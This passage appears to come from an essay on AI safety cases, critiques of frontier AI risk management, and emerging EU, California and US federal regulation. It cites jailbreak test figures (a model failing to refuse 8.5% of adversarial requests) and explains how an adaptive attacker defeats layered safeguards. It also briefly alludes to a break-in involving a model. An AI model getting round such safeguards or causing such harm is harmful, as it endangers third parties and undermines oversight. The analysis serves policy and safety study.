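Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth having. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that his complaint applies to "paper safety", the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave condemned. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't settle whether a company under commercial pressure will produce a proper safety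 case.

### Lack of rigour or lack of science

The harshest critics think AI companies use the language of safety engineering without its discipline. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". They argue that companies replace established methods and terms with vague ones, and that talk of an arms race and speculative future dangers helps justify weaker limits. In their view, the acceptable risk to human life is a question for democratic debate, as it became for nuclear power, but AI companies are deciding it themselves.

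Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, share some of these worries but put more weight on missing knowledge. They think developers define the system too narrowly, for example by assessing the model but not the organisation that uses it. They also find that developers say too little about which risks are tolerable, and that the field has no theory for predicting a model's behaviour. They stress that critical systems require many times more confidence than everyday systems, and that everyday methods can't provide it.

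The jailbreak tests give a rough idea of the distance. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, or about 1 in 12, which for a safety function in rare use would only just reach SIL 1, the lowest integrity level. Three independent layers that were each this good would fail together about 1 time in 1,600, which would reach SIL 3. But an attacker who has learned to beat one layer will word the next request to beat all of them, so the layers won't fail independently. (The comparison is harsh on OpenAI, because testers chose those requests for their difficulty.)

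Campos and colleagues are more optimistic, since they think developers could adopt most of established risk management now. Ziosi and colleagues take a position in between. They sort the open problems into those where scientists don't yet agree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees what to do but companies haven't done it. They warn that some new AI practices may undermine established ones, but they deliberately propose no solutions.

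That sorting helps show where each critic is right. Predicting how a neural network will behave in a new situation is a scientific problem that more rigour alone won't solve, but developers can state how much risk is acceptable without any new science. HSE published limits for the British public without knowing the true risk of every factory. A laboratory could likewise publish the highest yearly chance of a thousand deaths it would tolerate, even if it could only roughly estimate whether it was within that limit. Khlaaf and West's criticism seems justified on this point, although the pauses at OpenAI show that its thresholds do affect what it does.

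### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must define tiers of risk, explain how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The code sets no numerical limit, so each company writes its own acceptance rule, much as medical device makers do under ISO 14971.

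OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of how a company uses this freedom. Its threshold for systemic risks is much the same as that in California's SB 53, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. To accept a risk, OpenAI must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This is a useful practice from safety cases, but the decision still depends on OpenAI's "holistic judgment".

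California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for a breach. The law lets developers choose the level of risk, which gives them a reason to set loose limits, since missing a strict one would break the law. OpenAI (2026) describes its Governance Framework as a response to legal requirements and its Preparedness Framework as containing practices that go beyond them. California may therefore find it harder to enforce the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework.

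OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that federal law adopt the approach of state laws such as California's, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model.

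The proposals differ in what else they would require. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is close to how Europe treats driverless cars. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. Under that liability rule, OpenAI might have had to pay for damage from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, regardless of how its framework defined acceptable risk.
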